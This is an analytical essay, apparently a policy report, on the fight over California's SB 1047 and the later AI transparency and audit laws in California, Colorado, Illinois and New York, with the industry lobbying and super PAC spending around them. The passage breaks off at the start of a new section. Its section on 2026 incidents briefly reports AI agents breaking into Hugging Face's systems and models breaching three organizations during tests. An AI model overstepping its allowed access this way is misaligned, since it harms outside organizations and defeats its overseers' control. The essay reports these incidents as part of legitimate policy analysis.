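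Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of those eight Democrats, argued that researchers did not yet have reliable standards and tests to base such a law on, and that the government could do more about weapons by controlling the physical materials needed to make them. They added that a state law would do little to stop someone from publishing a dangerous model elsewhere. Both had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal override, but they thought states should defer to Washington on this subject.

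### Which charges held up

Supporters of the bill called several of the campaign's claims false, and they were right about the most alarming one. The Y Combinator letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. The claim had some basis, because the bill at that stage required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have sent anyone to prison. Andreessen Horowitz described the risk more accurately on its website, as jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator.

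In an August 2 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) added the reasonable criticism that the bill, as drafted, would make executives swear to guesses about which harms were likely. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements less informative.

The firm was less convincing when it argued that the $100 million threshold would catch start-ups because several AI companies in its portfolio had raised more than that. The threshold applied to the cost of the computing power for one model, and a company that raises $100 million rarely spends it all on a single training run. The letter's argument about fine-tuning was stronger. Under the version of the bill the firm was criticizing, a company that fine-tuned a covered model could be regulated regardless of how much it had spent, and computing gets cheaper every year.

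The argument over open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, was more evenly balanced. Li claimed in an op-ed that the shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch", would in effect destroy the open-source community. The requirement applied only to models the developer still controlled, so nobody would have had to shut down copies that others had downloaded. Alexander adds that Li's op-ed did not disclose that she had founded a start-up with Andreessen Horowitz's backing.

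Open developers had a real grievance, though. A cheaply modified copy of a released model remained partly the original developer's responsibility, and a company that publishes its model cannot stop strangers from removing the safeguards. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that this would push developers to keep their best models closed. The final text reduced the problem by excluding harms that the model had not materially helped to cause, but a company that released its models, such as Meta, would still have taken on more legal risk than one that kept them on its own servers.

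In *Setting the Record Straight*, supporters also disputed the eight House Democrats' claim that the bill would force developers to follow federal testing guidance that did not exist. NIST had published some guidance in July, and the bill would have required developers only to consider it.

### Amendments and final positions

In mid-August the bill's sponsors accepted changes that met many of these objections. Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists them from the sponsors' side in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amended bill dropped the penalty of perjury and a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, whose main tasks went to an existing agency. Civil penalties would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, rather than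 provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The amendments also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

Anthropic had declined to support the earlier version and offered a long list of amendments. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred and that the state could issue binding rules for auditors.

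Anthropic also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the resistance. It thought they had paid attention to unnecessary burdens only "very late in the process", and warned that one of the worst things that could happen to the field was for people to associate catastrophic-risk rules with burdensome or illogical ones. Because Anthropic wanted some such law to pass, its criticism deserves more weight than the same point from Andreessen Horowitz.

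OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks, that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that engineers might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was largely right, so no amendment could have satisfied the company. OpenAI dropped its view that safety rules must be federal when it backed the Illinois audit law two years later.

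ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with objections. On August 22, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, calling its requirements premature. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building its own frontier models, endorsed the bill.

The concessions therefore won cautious support from one company but did not change the main opponents' positions. Lofgren and Eshoo thanked Wiener for the improvements but still asked the Assembly to reject the bill. Alexander concluded that opponents had ignored the compromises, and he doubted that diluting the bill further would have persuaded anyone. But the changes came about two weeks before the final votes, when most opponents had already taken a public position and would have found it awkward to retreat. The episode is good evidence that late concessions do little to reduce opposition, but weaker evidence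 about how opponents would have responded to a milder bill in February.

The campaign did not sway most legislators. The state Senate passed an early version of the bill in May by 32 to 1, and the Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 to 15, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The final Senate vote was 29 to 9, according to the office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, so opposition had grown since May but was still far too small to stop the bill.

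Opponents of SB 1047 published a poll whose wording Alexander considers heavily slanted. Supporters then worked with opponents to agree on a fair description of the bill, and Californians favored it by 62 to 25 percent in a poll using that description.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

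Alexander replied that nobody in the debate had wanted tighter rules for small models. Opponents had feared the bill would cover them, and supporters had promised it would not. Newsom did describe the bill correctly, though. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so the bill could never have covered a cheap model built for biology.

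Alexander's sources read the point about high-risk settings as a preference for regulating the uses of AI instead of the models. Regulating uses works when a company adapts a model to do legal work, because the company can be held to account, but not when a terrorist group adapts a model to design a weapon, which is the kind of case the bill's authors had in mind.

Many supporters did not believe Newsom had given his real reasons. Alexander blames wealthy technology investors, above all Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and apparently lobbied against the bill. Alexander infers this from who owed whom a favor. He offers no direct evidence that a donor changed the governor's mind, and he admits he doesn't fully understand why Conway cared. He also thinks Andreessen Horowitz, though the loudest opponent, may not have been the most influential.

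Newsom did not adopt the argument that states should stay out of AI regulation. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, and the following year he signed SB 53, a lighter law on the same subject.

The stock market's reaction to the veto was a rough check on the warnings of economic disaster. Betting markets had put the chance of a signature at 33 percent the day before, so if the bill had threatened great damage to the industry, AI shares should have jumped when it was vetoed. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Alexander points out that Uber's shares had gained 35 percent when California voters relaxed a law on gig workers.

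This rules out a catastrophic loss for those four companies but not a moderate one. If the law would have cut their value by 3 percent, removing a one-third chance of enactment should have raised their shares by only 1 percent, which is easy to miss among ordinary daily movements. It also does not directly measure the effect on OpenAI or the start-ups, whose shares did not trade publicly.

### Accelerationism before the bill

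Accelerationists were arguing against limits on AI before Wiener wrote SB 1047. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name is a play on effective altruism, began on Twitter in 2022 among a few pseudonymous writers. They treated technological and economic growth as an almost physical process that people should speed up and not try to steer. In December 2023, Forbes identified the best known of them, who called himself Beff Jezos, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and the founder of a chip start-up.

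Marc Andreessen gave these ideas money and respectability. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he compared some AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported Prohibition, sincere people whose laws mainly enriched bootleggers. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he published that October, listed existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress and argued that slowing AI down would cost lives. It named Beff Jezos as one of its "patron saints".

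His firm moved into electoral politics at about the same time. In December 2023 his partner Ben Horowitz announced that it would back candidates who supported an optimistic view of technology and oppose those who didn't. In July 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, the two men published *The Little Tech Agenda*, a political program for start-ups. Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump the same month.

Alliance for the Future, a nonprofit led by executive director Brian Chau, launched in early 2024 to lobby in Washington against policies AI safety groups wanted. It was an early attempt to give the online accelerationist movement a conventional advocacy group.

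| Date | Calls for limits on AI | Accelerationists and their allies |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | Pseudonymous writers start e/acc |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute's open letter asks for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on the risk of extinction | |
| June 2023 | | Andreessen publishes *Why AI Will Save the World* |
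| September 2023 | Wiener publishes an outline of his bill | |
| October 2023 | Biden signs his executive order (October 30) | Andreessen publishes his manifesto (October 16) |
| November 2023 | | Andreessen Horowitz writes to Biden against AI regulation |
| December 2023 | | Horowitz announces support for candidates who favor technology |
| Early 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 (February 7) | Chau and others launch Alliance for the Future |
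| Summer 2024 | Wiener amends the bill and the legislature passes it | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaign against it |

The order of events makes it hard to blame the bill for accelerationism. The movement existed a year before the best-known calls for a pause, and Andreessen had made the campaign's main argument, that well-meaning activists were serving big companies, eight months before Wiener introduced the bill. His manifesto came a month after the outline, but he was attacking a broad climate of opinion, and an outline of a state bill is unlikely to have prompted it. Horowitz's political plans also extended beyond AI, since the firm had large investments in crypto.

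The calls for a pause are a more plausible trigger. Andreessen's essay appeared about ten weeks after the open letter and a week after the extinction statement, and it largely rebutted the fears they raised. Without the bill, the firm would probably still have had a political operation and a set of arguments, but it would not have had a reason to use them in Sacramento in the summer of 2024.

The firm also made doubtful claims before the bill existed. The critical essay *Lies and deception* points out that the firm told Biden in a November 2023 letter that the "black box" nature of AI models had been "resolved". At that time, nobody could fully explain how a large model reached its answers.

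### Ngo on power and Chau on lawmakers

Accelerationists often attacked the people behind the bill and their funders more fiercely than its clauses. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, offered an explanation in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and favors people who share its concerns for jobs and grants. He thought it did this more than most advocacy groups because its members feel great urgency and focus on elites.

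Ngo argued that outsiders can't verify a group's motives, so they judge it by whether its power is growing, and resist if it is. He counted the accelerationist movement, hostile journalism and criticism of billionaire funding as examples of this resistance. He expected these struggles to grow as more people realized that control over AI matters. He advised advocates to inform the public, support competent officials whether or not they worry about AI risk, and stop seeing it as their job to "ensure" a good outcome. He didn't think they should do whatever it takes to avoid criticism, since that often does more harm than the criticism itself.

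Events fit his account fairly well. The accelerationists named themselves after effective altruism before any AI safety rule existed in the United States, which suggests that they were reacting to the movement and its influence. If so, a gentler bill would not have calmed them. But the theory explains the opposition of OpenAI, Google and the Chamber of Commerce much less well. They had ordinary business reasons to resist new liability and would probably have done so even if a labor union had proposed the bill.

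A later reviewer of Ngo's essay thought it had little practical value. The reviewer argued that American politics polarizes almost any prominent subject, so advocates cannot avoid polarization by behaving better and must weigh it against the public attention they need to pass laws. SB 1047 is an awkward example for both Ngo and the reviewer, since the main split over the bill was within the Democratic Party and within the industry.

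Chau made a stronger claim while the bill was pending. He wrote in his newsletter, From the New World, that a wave of lawmakers had become more optimistic about AI within six months of the bill's introduction. In his view, AI safety advocates had taken advantage of the fact that academics and companies saw little reason to talk to legislators before SB 1047. Once the bill alarmed those groups, he argued, lawmakers heard the other side.

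Chau was probably right about the vacuum. Lengerich and the companies that signed the Y Combinator letter became active because of the bill, and research on lobbying suggests that groups drawn in by government attention tend to stay active. His claim about lawmakers is weaker, and he had an interest in it because he led a group that lobbied against AI safety policy. His main evidence is a list of Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill. But Lofgren and Eshoo said they would support its whistleblower protections and praised the requirement that developers publish their safety plans, so they were still open to regulating frontier AI.

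The timing is also a problem for Chau. He quotes an article by Dean Ball that credits the calmer mood in Washington to forums that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held from the fall of 2023, months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. More than 150 people attended, including AI researchers and representatives of teachers' unions. California's legislators, who heard more of the campaign than anyone, passed the bill by large margins, and in 2025 the US Senate voted almost unanimously to let states keep regulating AI.

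### After the veto

SB 1047 never became law, so its opponents did not reverse an existing policy, but the fight left both sides better prepared. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, claimed in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Sponsors often make such claims after a defeat, but supporters did gain new allies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, had endorsed the bill, as had the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

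Alexander had not expected a fair hearing from the left, but the socialist magazines Jacobin and Current Affairs covered the bill sympathetically. He thought the fight had shown that AI safety advocates would stand up to technology billionaires, though he warned against reading too much into the coverage because the Jacobin writer was an effective altruist. After the veto, some supporters talked of allying with unions and other critics of the industry behind a much broader bill. Ball advised them to split up SB 1047 instead, and Alexander replied, "That already was the compromise," a line he credited to the socialists.

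Opponents kept a network of founders, academics and members of Congress who had already signed on against the bill, along with policy staff who had fought it through a legislative session and messages they had tested. OpenAI had complained that the bill would contribute to a patchwork of state laws, and leading California Democrats had supported that complaint by asking the state to defer to Washington. It became the standard argument for preemption once Trump was in office. Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047 mainly with letters and a website, helped launch Leading the Future the following year.

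The veto also delayed the first mandatory audits of frontier developers from 2026, under SB 1047, to 2028, under the Illinois law.

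## Modest transparency laws after SB 1047

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened experts to work out how California should regulate frontier models. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same senator. In 2026 Illinois adopted a stricter law with support from OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and complained about SB 53. People who favor starting small think each law made the next one easier to pass. Andreessen Horowitz had predicted this and gave it as the main reason to oppose SB 53.

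### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 works mostly through disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers of frontier models must publish transparency reports and a framework for governing their risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. Incident reports are due within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law also revives the public computing cluster from SB 1047.

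Each year from January 2027, the state must also publish summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports and reconsider which models and companies the law should cover. These duties matter for the argument about small wins because legislators can build on them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency and collecting the evidence that later regulation will need.

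SB 53 does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Legislators also cut its audit requirement in early September 2025, shortly before the final votes, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. Most leading developers already had an internal policy of the kind the law requires, so the law mainly prevented them from quietly dropping it.

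Critics of weak rules can reasonably object that a disclosure law mostly lets the public see a company's safety plan. If the plan is poor, outsiders can criticize it, but the state has little power to make the company improve it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored California's law against ten principles for governing frontier AI, found only partial or vague alignment, and called the regime "foundational but limited".

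SB 53 passed much more easily than SB 1047, with a 37 to 0 vote in the state Senate (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Part of the reason may be that a former critic helped shape it. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-led Newsom's expert group, and Wiener said the group's work heavily influenced his new bill. SB 53 was also milder than SB 1047, and it is unclear how much each factor helped.

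### Where the companies stood

The table compares five companies' public positions on SB 1047, SB 53 and the 2026 measures. A dash means the company's position is not established, not that the company is neutral.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Illinois audit law, SB 315 (2026) | California auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it before passage | Supported | – |
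| OpenAI | Opposed | Objected beforehand, welcomed it afterwards | Supported | Supported |
| Meta | Objected | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it | – | – |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | – | – | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Led the public campaign against it | Opposed, while praising some provisions | – | – |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's change of position in KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. He had feared that the tests in SB 1047 were too rigid and would quickly go out of date, and he liked that SB 53 treated large and small companies differently. The change was small, because Anthropic had wanted some law of this kind all along.

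Meta's position changed more. Local News Matters reported that in 2024 Meta told legislators SB 1047 would deter innovation in California, while Google predicted that the state would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, a Meta spokesperson called SB 53 a positive step a year later, but by then Newsom had signed the bill and opposition could no longer achieve anything.

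OpenAI warned Newsom in a letter that SB 53 would duplicate federal and international requirements, according to Industry Insider. After the bill became law, the company said it was pleased that California had created a path toward "harmonization" with the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* reports that trade groups whose members include some AI companies, such as CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, had urged Newsom to veto the bill. Opposition from trade groups can make it easier for their members to be gracious about a law.

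The Illinois law is the most important entry in the table because it requires the audits that California had dropped eight months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it throughout, and it passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards to guide them.

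The sponsors also made concessions. They clarified who could serve as an auditor, protected companies' proprietary information, ruled out private lawsuits and postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, in 2027 companies must only file basic corporate information and refrain from making false statements about risk. The requirements for frameworks, incident reports and audits take effect in 2028.

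OpenAI's support for the two California laws is weaker evidence, because both regulate auditors and neither requires AI developers to use one. SB 813 sets criteria for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors starting in 2029. According to Mondaq, an audit can also help a company reduce its legal liability under one of the laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) names the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, as an opponent that feared a separate Californian audit regime while national and international standards were still developing.

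Only OpenAI has a known position on every measure in the table, so the evidence that companies became more accepting depends heavily on one company. If Google and Meta objected to the Illinois audits in private, the trend would look much weaker.

### Colorado's broad law

Colorado began with a much broader law, SB 24-205, adopted in May 2024. It aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care. Businesses that built or used these systems would have had to assess the systems' impact, run risk management programs and make detailed disclosures.

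Colorado's AI law drew immediate objections, and Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement* reports that Governor Jared Polis himself soon worried that it went too far. Legislators could not agree on amendments in 2025, so they delayed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* describes what followed. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined its side on April 24. A magistrate judge put enforcement on hold on April 27. Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, and it became law on May 14.

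The 2024 law therefore never took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the new law drops the duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, the risk management programs, the annual impact assessments and the duty to report problems to the attorney general. Companies must still tell people when an automated system will influence a decision about them, explain an unfavorable result within 30 days, and offer a chance to correct errors and get a human review.

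Even this narrower law may not be enforceable in January. The state has to adopt detailed rules and had not done so by October 26. Once it does, xAI has 28 days to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general has agreed not to pursue violations that occur up to two weeks after the court decides that request. Both sides asked for this arrangement, so the judge has not ruled that either version of the law is unconstitutional.

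Colorado's AI law may be weaker evidence for starting small than it looks. The state imposed costly duties on many companies, and opponents had two years to weaken the law before anyone had to comply. But the law also differed from SB 53 in subject. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's discrimination rules would force developers to take account of race and sex, a charge it could not easily make against SB 53, which deals with risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. A smaller Colorado law on discrimination might have drawn the same lawsuit.

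Breadth probably did matter in one way, because a law that covers employers, lenders and insurers brings in business groups that already have members in every legislator's district, as OSHA did in the 1970s.

The delay before Illinois's audits begin could expose its law to the same pressure as Colorado's. Colorado originally left 21 months between signing its law and applying it, and Illinois has left 18 months before the audits begin. The Illinois law covers fewer companies, and they are friendlier to it, but they too have time to seek changes before they have to pay for compliance.

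### Calming opponents or alerting them

A mild rule usually meets less opposition than a harsh one, and SB 53 is an example. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53's "measure of legislative restraint", according to AI News' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. His praise is not evidence for inoculation, the stronger claim that passing a mild rule reduces opposition to the next, stricter one, because he might oppose a stricter law as firmly as he opposed SB 1047.

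Inoculation could work through familiarity, as companies learn that reporting to a state agency doesn't ruin them. But SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, less than five months before the Illinois legislature voted, so companies had little time to change their minds through experience.

Lower compliance costs are a more plausible way for a first law to weaken opposition to stricter ones. A company that has already written a safety framework and set up an incident process for California has done much of what Illinois requires, and an audit of the same framework adds mainly the auditor's fee and the risk of an embarrassing report. In the earlier model, the first law makes each further increase in strictness cost less, so opponents have less reason to spend money fighting it.

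Companies that expect more state laws whatever they do may also want those laws to closely copy one they already follow. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, though Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told KQED that federal standards were still essential to avoid a patchwork. The Illinois sponsors modeled their bill on California's and New York's, and Dougherty describes it as similar in most ways to both. OpenAI therefore had a self-interested reason for supporting it.

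The opposite argument is that a small law alerts opponents before it gives the public much protection. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, told Reuters that the "biggest danger" of SB 53 was the precedent for states to take the lead. Making SB 53 cheaper to comply with would not have answered his complaint, which was about later laws in other states. *The U.S.’s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills* also quotes him objecting to states trying to "dictate how technologists build technology". Opponents like him have strong reason to fight a small law, because small laws are the easiest to copy.

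McCune was right about the precedent, since New York and Illinois adopted related laws within ten months. But SB 53 can't have been the first warning, because the moratorium proposal and Leading the Future both preceded it. Trump's order against state laws came later but revived the moratorium's aim.

Sponsors, lobbyists and friendly legislators have a limited number of sessions in which to act, so working on weak disclosure laws also leaves them less time to pursue audits. The resulting delay was probably small, months at most, since the audit clause failed in California and passed in Illinois within the same year. It would be longer if legislators decided that a disclosure law had settled the matter.

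### A small law as the next starting point

*Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) models the choice between a partial reform and waiting. A law stays in place until somebody replaces it, so today's law becomes the next government's starting point for bargaining. In the model, a proposer drafts a new policy, and a veto player accepts it or keeps the existing one. An election may then replace either of them before a second round.

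The veto player accepts any policy that is at least as close to what she wants as the existing one. If she wants *r* and the existing policy is *s*, the furthest a proposer can move it is to the point equally far away on the other side of *r*:

new policy = 2*r* − *s*

A proposer who wants to move the policy in a direction the veto player dislikes gets nothing, and the existing policy stays.

Suppose AI rules run from 0 (no rules) to 12 (very strict), and existing law stands at 5. The proposer who favors safety rules wants 12, and the one who opposes them wants 0. Today's veto player wants 6, so the proposer who favors safety rules can get a law of up to 7. A future veto player may want 8 or 4. The table shows the resulting law in the second round.

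| Who holds power later | Nothing passed now (5) | Modest law now (6) | Strictest available law now (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer wants 12, veto player wants 8 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Proposer wants 0, veto player wants 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Proposer and veto player want to move in opposite directions | 5 | 6 | 7 |

In the middle row, where opponents win both positions, a stricter law now surprisingly leads to weaker rules later. A veto player who wants 4 is unhappier with a law of 7 than with a law of 5, so she will accept a more drastic repeal to get rid of it. The top row also shows a drawback, because supporters who win both positions can move policy further if they have not already relieved the pressure for change. When power is split, the law survives, and passing it early is a clear gain.

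Whether to act now therefore depends on how likely each outcome is. Let *p* be the chance that opponents win both positions, and suppose that power is otherwise split. If the proposer's loss is the square of the distance between the law and what she wants, and she cares equally about now and later, she chooses the law *x* that minimizes

(12 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)(12 − *x*)² + *p*(4 + *x*)²

Her best choice is *x* = 12 − 8*p*, where *p* is the chance of a hostile takeover and today's veto player limits *x* to between 5 and 7. She should push for the strictest available law unless *p* exceeds 62.5 percent. At 75 percent the modest law of 6 is best, and above 87.5 percent she should seek no change. If the later period matters four times as much as the present, the 62.5 and 87.5 percent thresholds fall to about 39 and 55 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that fear of reversal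 is a good reason to hold back only when reversal is quite likely.

Inoculation is missing from this model. Buisseret and Bernhardt assume that laws do not change what politicians fundamentally want, though they accept that laws sometimes do, citing Margaret Thatcher's policy of letting tenants buy state housing. In the numerical example, a small change in preferences would be enough to offset the backlash. After a modest law of 6, the hostile outcome is 2, compared with 3 if nothing had passed. If living with the law moves the future veto player's preference from 4 to only 4.5, the hostile outcome returns to 3, and supporters are no worse off than if nothing had passed. Any larger shift leaves them better off even if their opponents win.

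In the model, opponents of strict rules also have a reason to pass mild ones. Someone who wants no rules may accept a law of strictness 7 today to avoid one of 11 tomorrow. Buisseret and Bernhardt suggest that Britain's Conservatives did something similar in 1867, when they extended the vote to working-class men and delayed further reform for nearly 20 years. They also quote an American climate group that opposed a 2009 bill because the public might see it as a win and conclude "that the problem is solved".

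An AI company that supports a disclosure law could be making this calculation. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices, and Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company was on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended uniform federal standards for public disclosure of testing and for incident reports. Disclosure and incident reporting are two of SB 53's central duties, so the draft would have moved much of what the state law covers to the federal government.

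Cimino said that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that Anthropic would revise its draft bill to leave states a larger role. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft's standard was not strong. Anthropic has supported more state rules than its rivals, so it is unlikely to be trying to hold regulation back. But the dispute shows how a modest state law can become something to trade for a federal standard.

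### The incidents of 2026

AI security incidents could also explain the apparent success of small laws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI acknowledged in its August technical report. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. News like this could push companies, legislators and the public toward stricter rules at the same time, regardless of what earlier laws had done.

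The two explanations predict different dates. If earlier laws softened the opposition, companies subject to those laws should have begun accepting stricter ones before July, and companies without that experience should have lagged behind. If the break-ins did it, positions should have changed after mid-July, and among companies with and without experience of the laws. The order of events was:

- September 2025: California legislators remove audits from SB 53, and Newsom signs it.
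- Late May 2026: Illinois legislators pass mandatory audits with support from OpenAI and Anthropic.
- June 18: Webster (2026), in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, reports that sponsors are already promoting SB 813 and AB 1405 together.
- July 6: Pritzker signs the Illinois law.
- July 11–13: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- September 9: Newsom signs the California pair. OpenAI announces its support the same day and asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.
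- September 18: Newsom orders officials to carry out the two laws faster.

The break-ins can't explain the Illinois law, because OpenAI backed it at least six weeks before they happened. That early support is the best evidence for inoculation in the AI record. The break-ins may well explain Newsom's September order, which brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing auditors inside AI companies. The order goes well beyond the laws he had signed nine days earlier. OpenAI's support for the two California bills is ambiguous, because it was announced after July but the bills date from July or earlier.

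The dates rule out one confounder but leave several others. Other alarming events came before the Illinois vote or soon after it. At the signing, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited an AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. He also alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had called too dangerous to release publicly. OpenAI may have been responding to a general sense that AI was becoming dangerous, and it had reason to want good relations with legislators in an election year.

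A comparison between companies is also missing. Google and Meta develop frontier models too, and their positions on the Illinois audits would show whether operating under SB 53 had changed the views of more than one skeptical company. Andreessen Horowitz would be a useful contrast because it invests in AI companies but has no safety framework of its own to file.

A proposal in Massachusetts is a harder test of OpenAI's new attitude. It would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, three times as often as the Illinois audits. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, published after the July break-ins, reports that Anthropic disagrees with the other two companies about the proposal. The split suggests that OpenAI will accept another state's version of a law it already has to follow, but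 will resist when a state asks for much more. If the break-ins had made companies accept whatever legislators proposed, or if SB 53 had steadily reduced resistance to stricter rules, OpenAI should have found this proposal easier to accept.

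## New York's RAISE Act, the industry super PAC and the 2026 elections

While some AI companies were adapting to state disclosure laws, several of the industry's richest investors tried to stop them by influencing who was elected to Congress. Their super PAC network, Leading the Future, chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, as its first target. He lost, but the attack also helped a rival network raise money and led two prominent donors to stop supporting Leading the Future.

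### From the failed moratorium to a super PAC

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws was a defeat for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, which had both supported the idea. Eight weeks later Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the super PAC Leading the Future. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that its other supporters included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. Conway had apparently lobbied against SB 1047 the year before.

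The fund's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told the Wall Street Journal that they were responding to "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment". This is the most direct evidence that the safety movement provoked the fund, though fundraisers have an incentive to exaggerate their opposition. In the same statement, Moffatt and Vlasto complained of a "patchwork of regulation", a phrase that covers hundreds of state bills unrelated to catastrophic risk. They wanted a single national framework in place of state rules.

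The network has several parts:

- Leading the Future, the main super PAC, collects most of the money and passes much of it on.
- Think Big works in Democratic races, and American Mission works in Republican ones.
- Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, runs advertisements about policy. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it planned to spend at least $10 million within months on making the case for federal instead of state rules.
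- Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC, appeared late in the 2026 campaign.

Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Several of the nonprofit's staff came from the same firm, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Some had also worked on the crypto industry's political campaigns.

By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the amount at more than $75 million. The larger figure probably included unpaid pledges, since NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as committed. Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave all $25 million that the main super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026.

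### How the fund was meant to work

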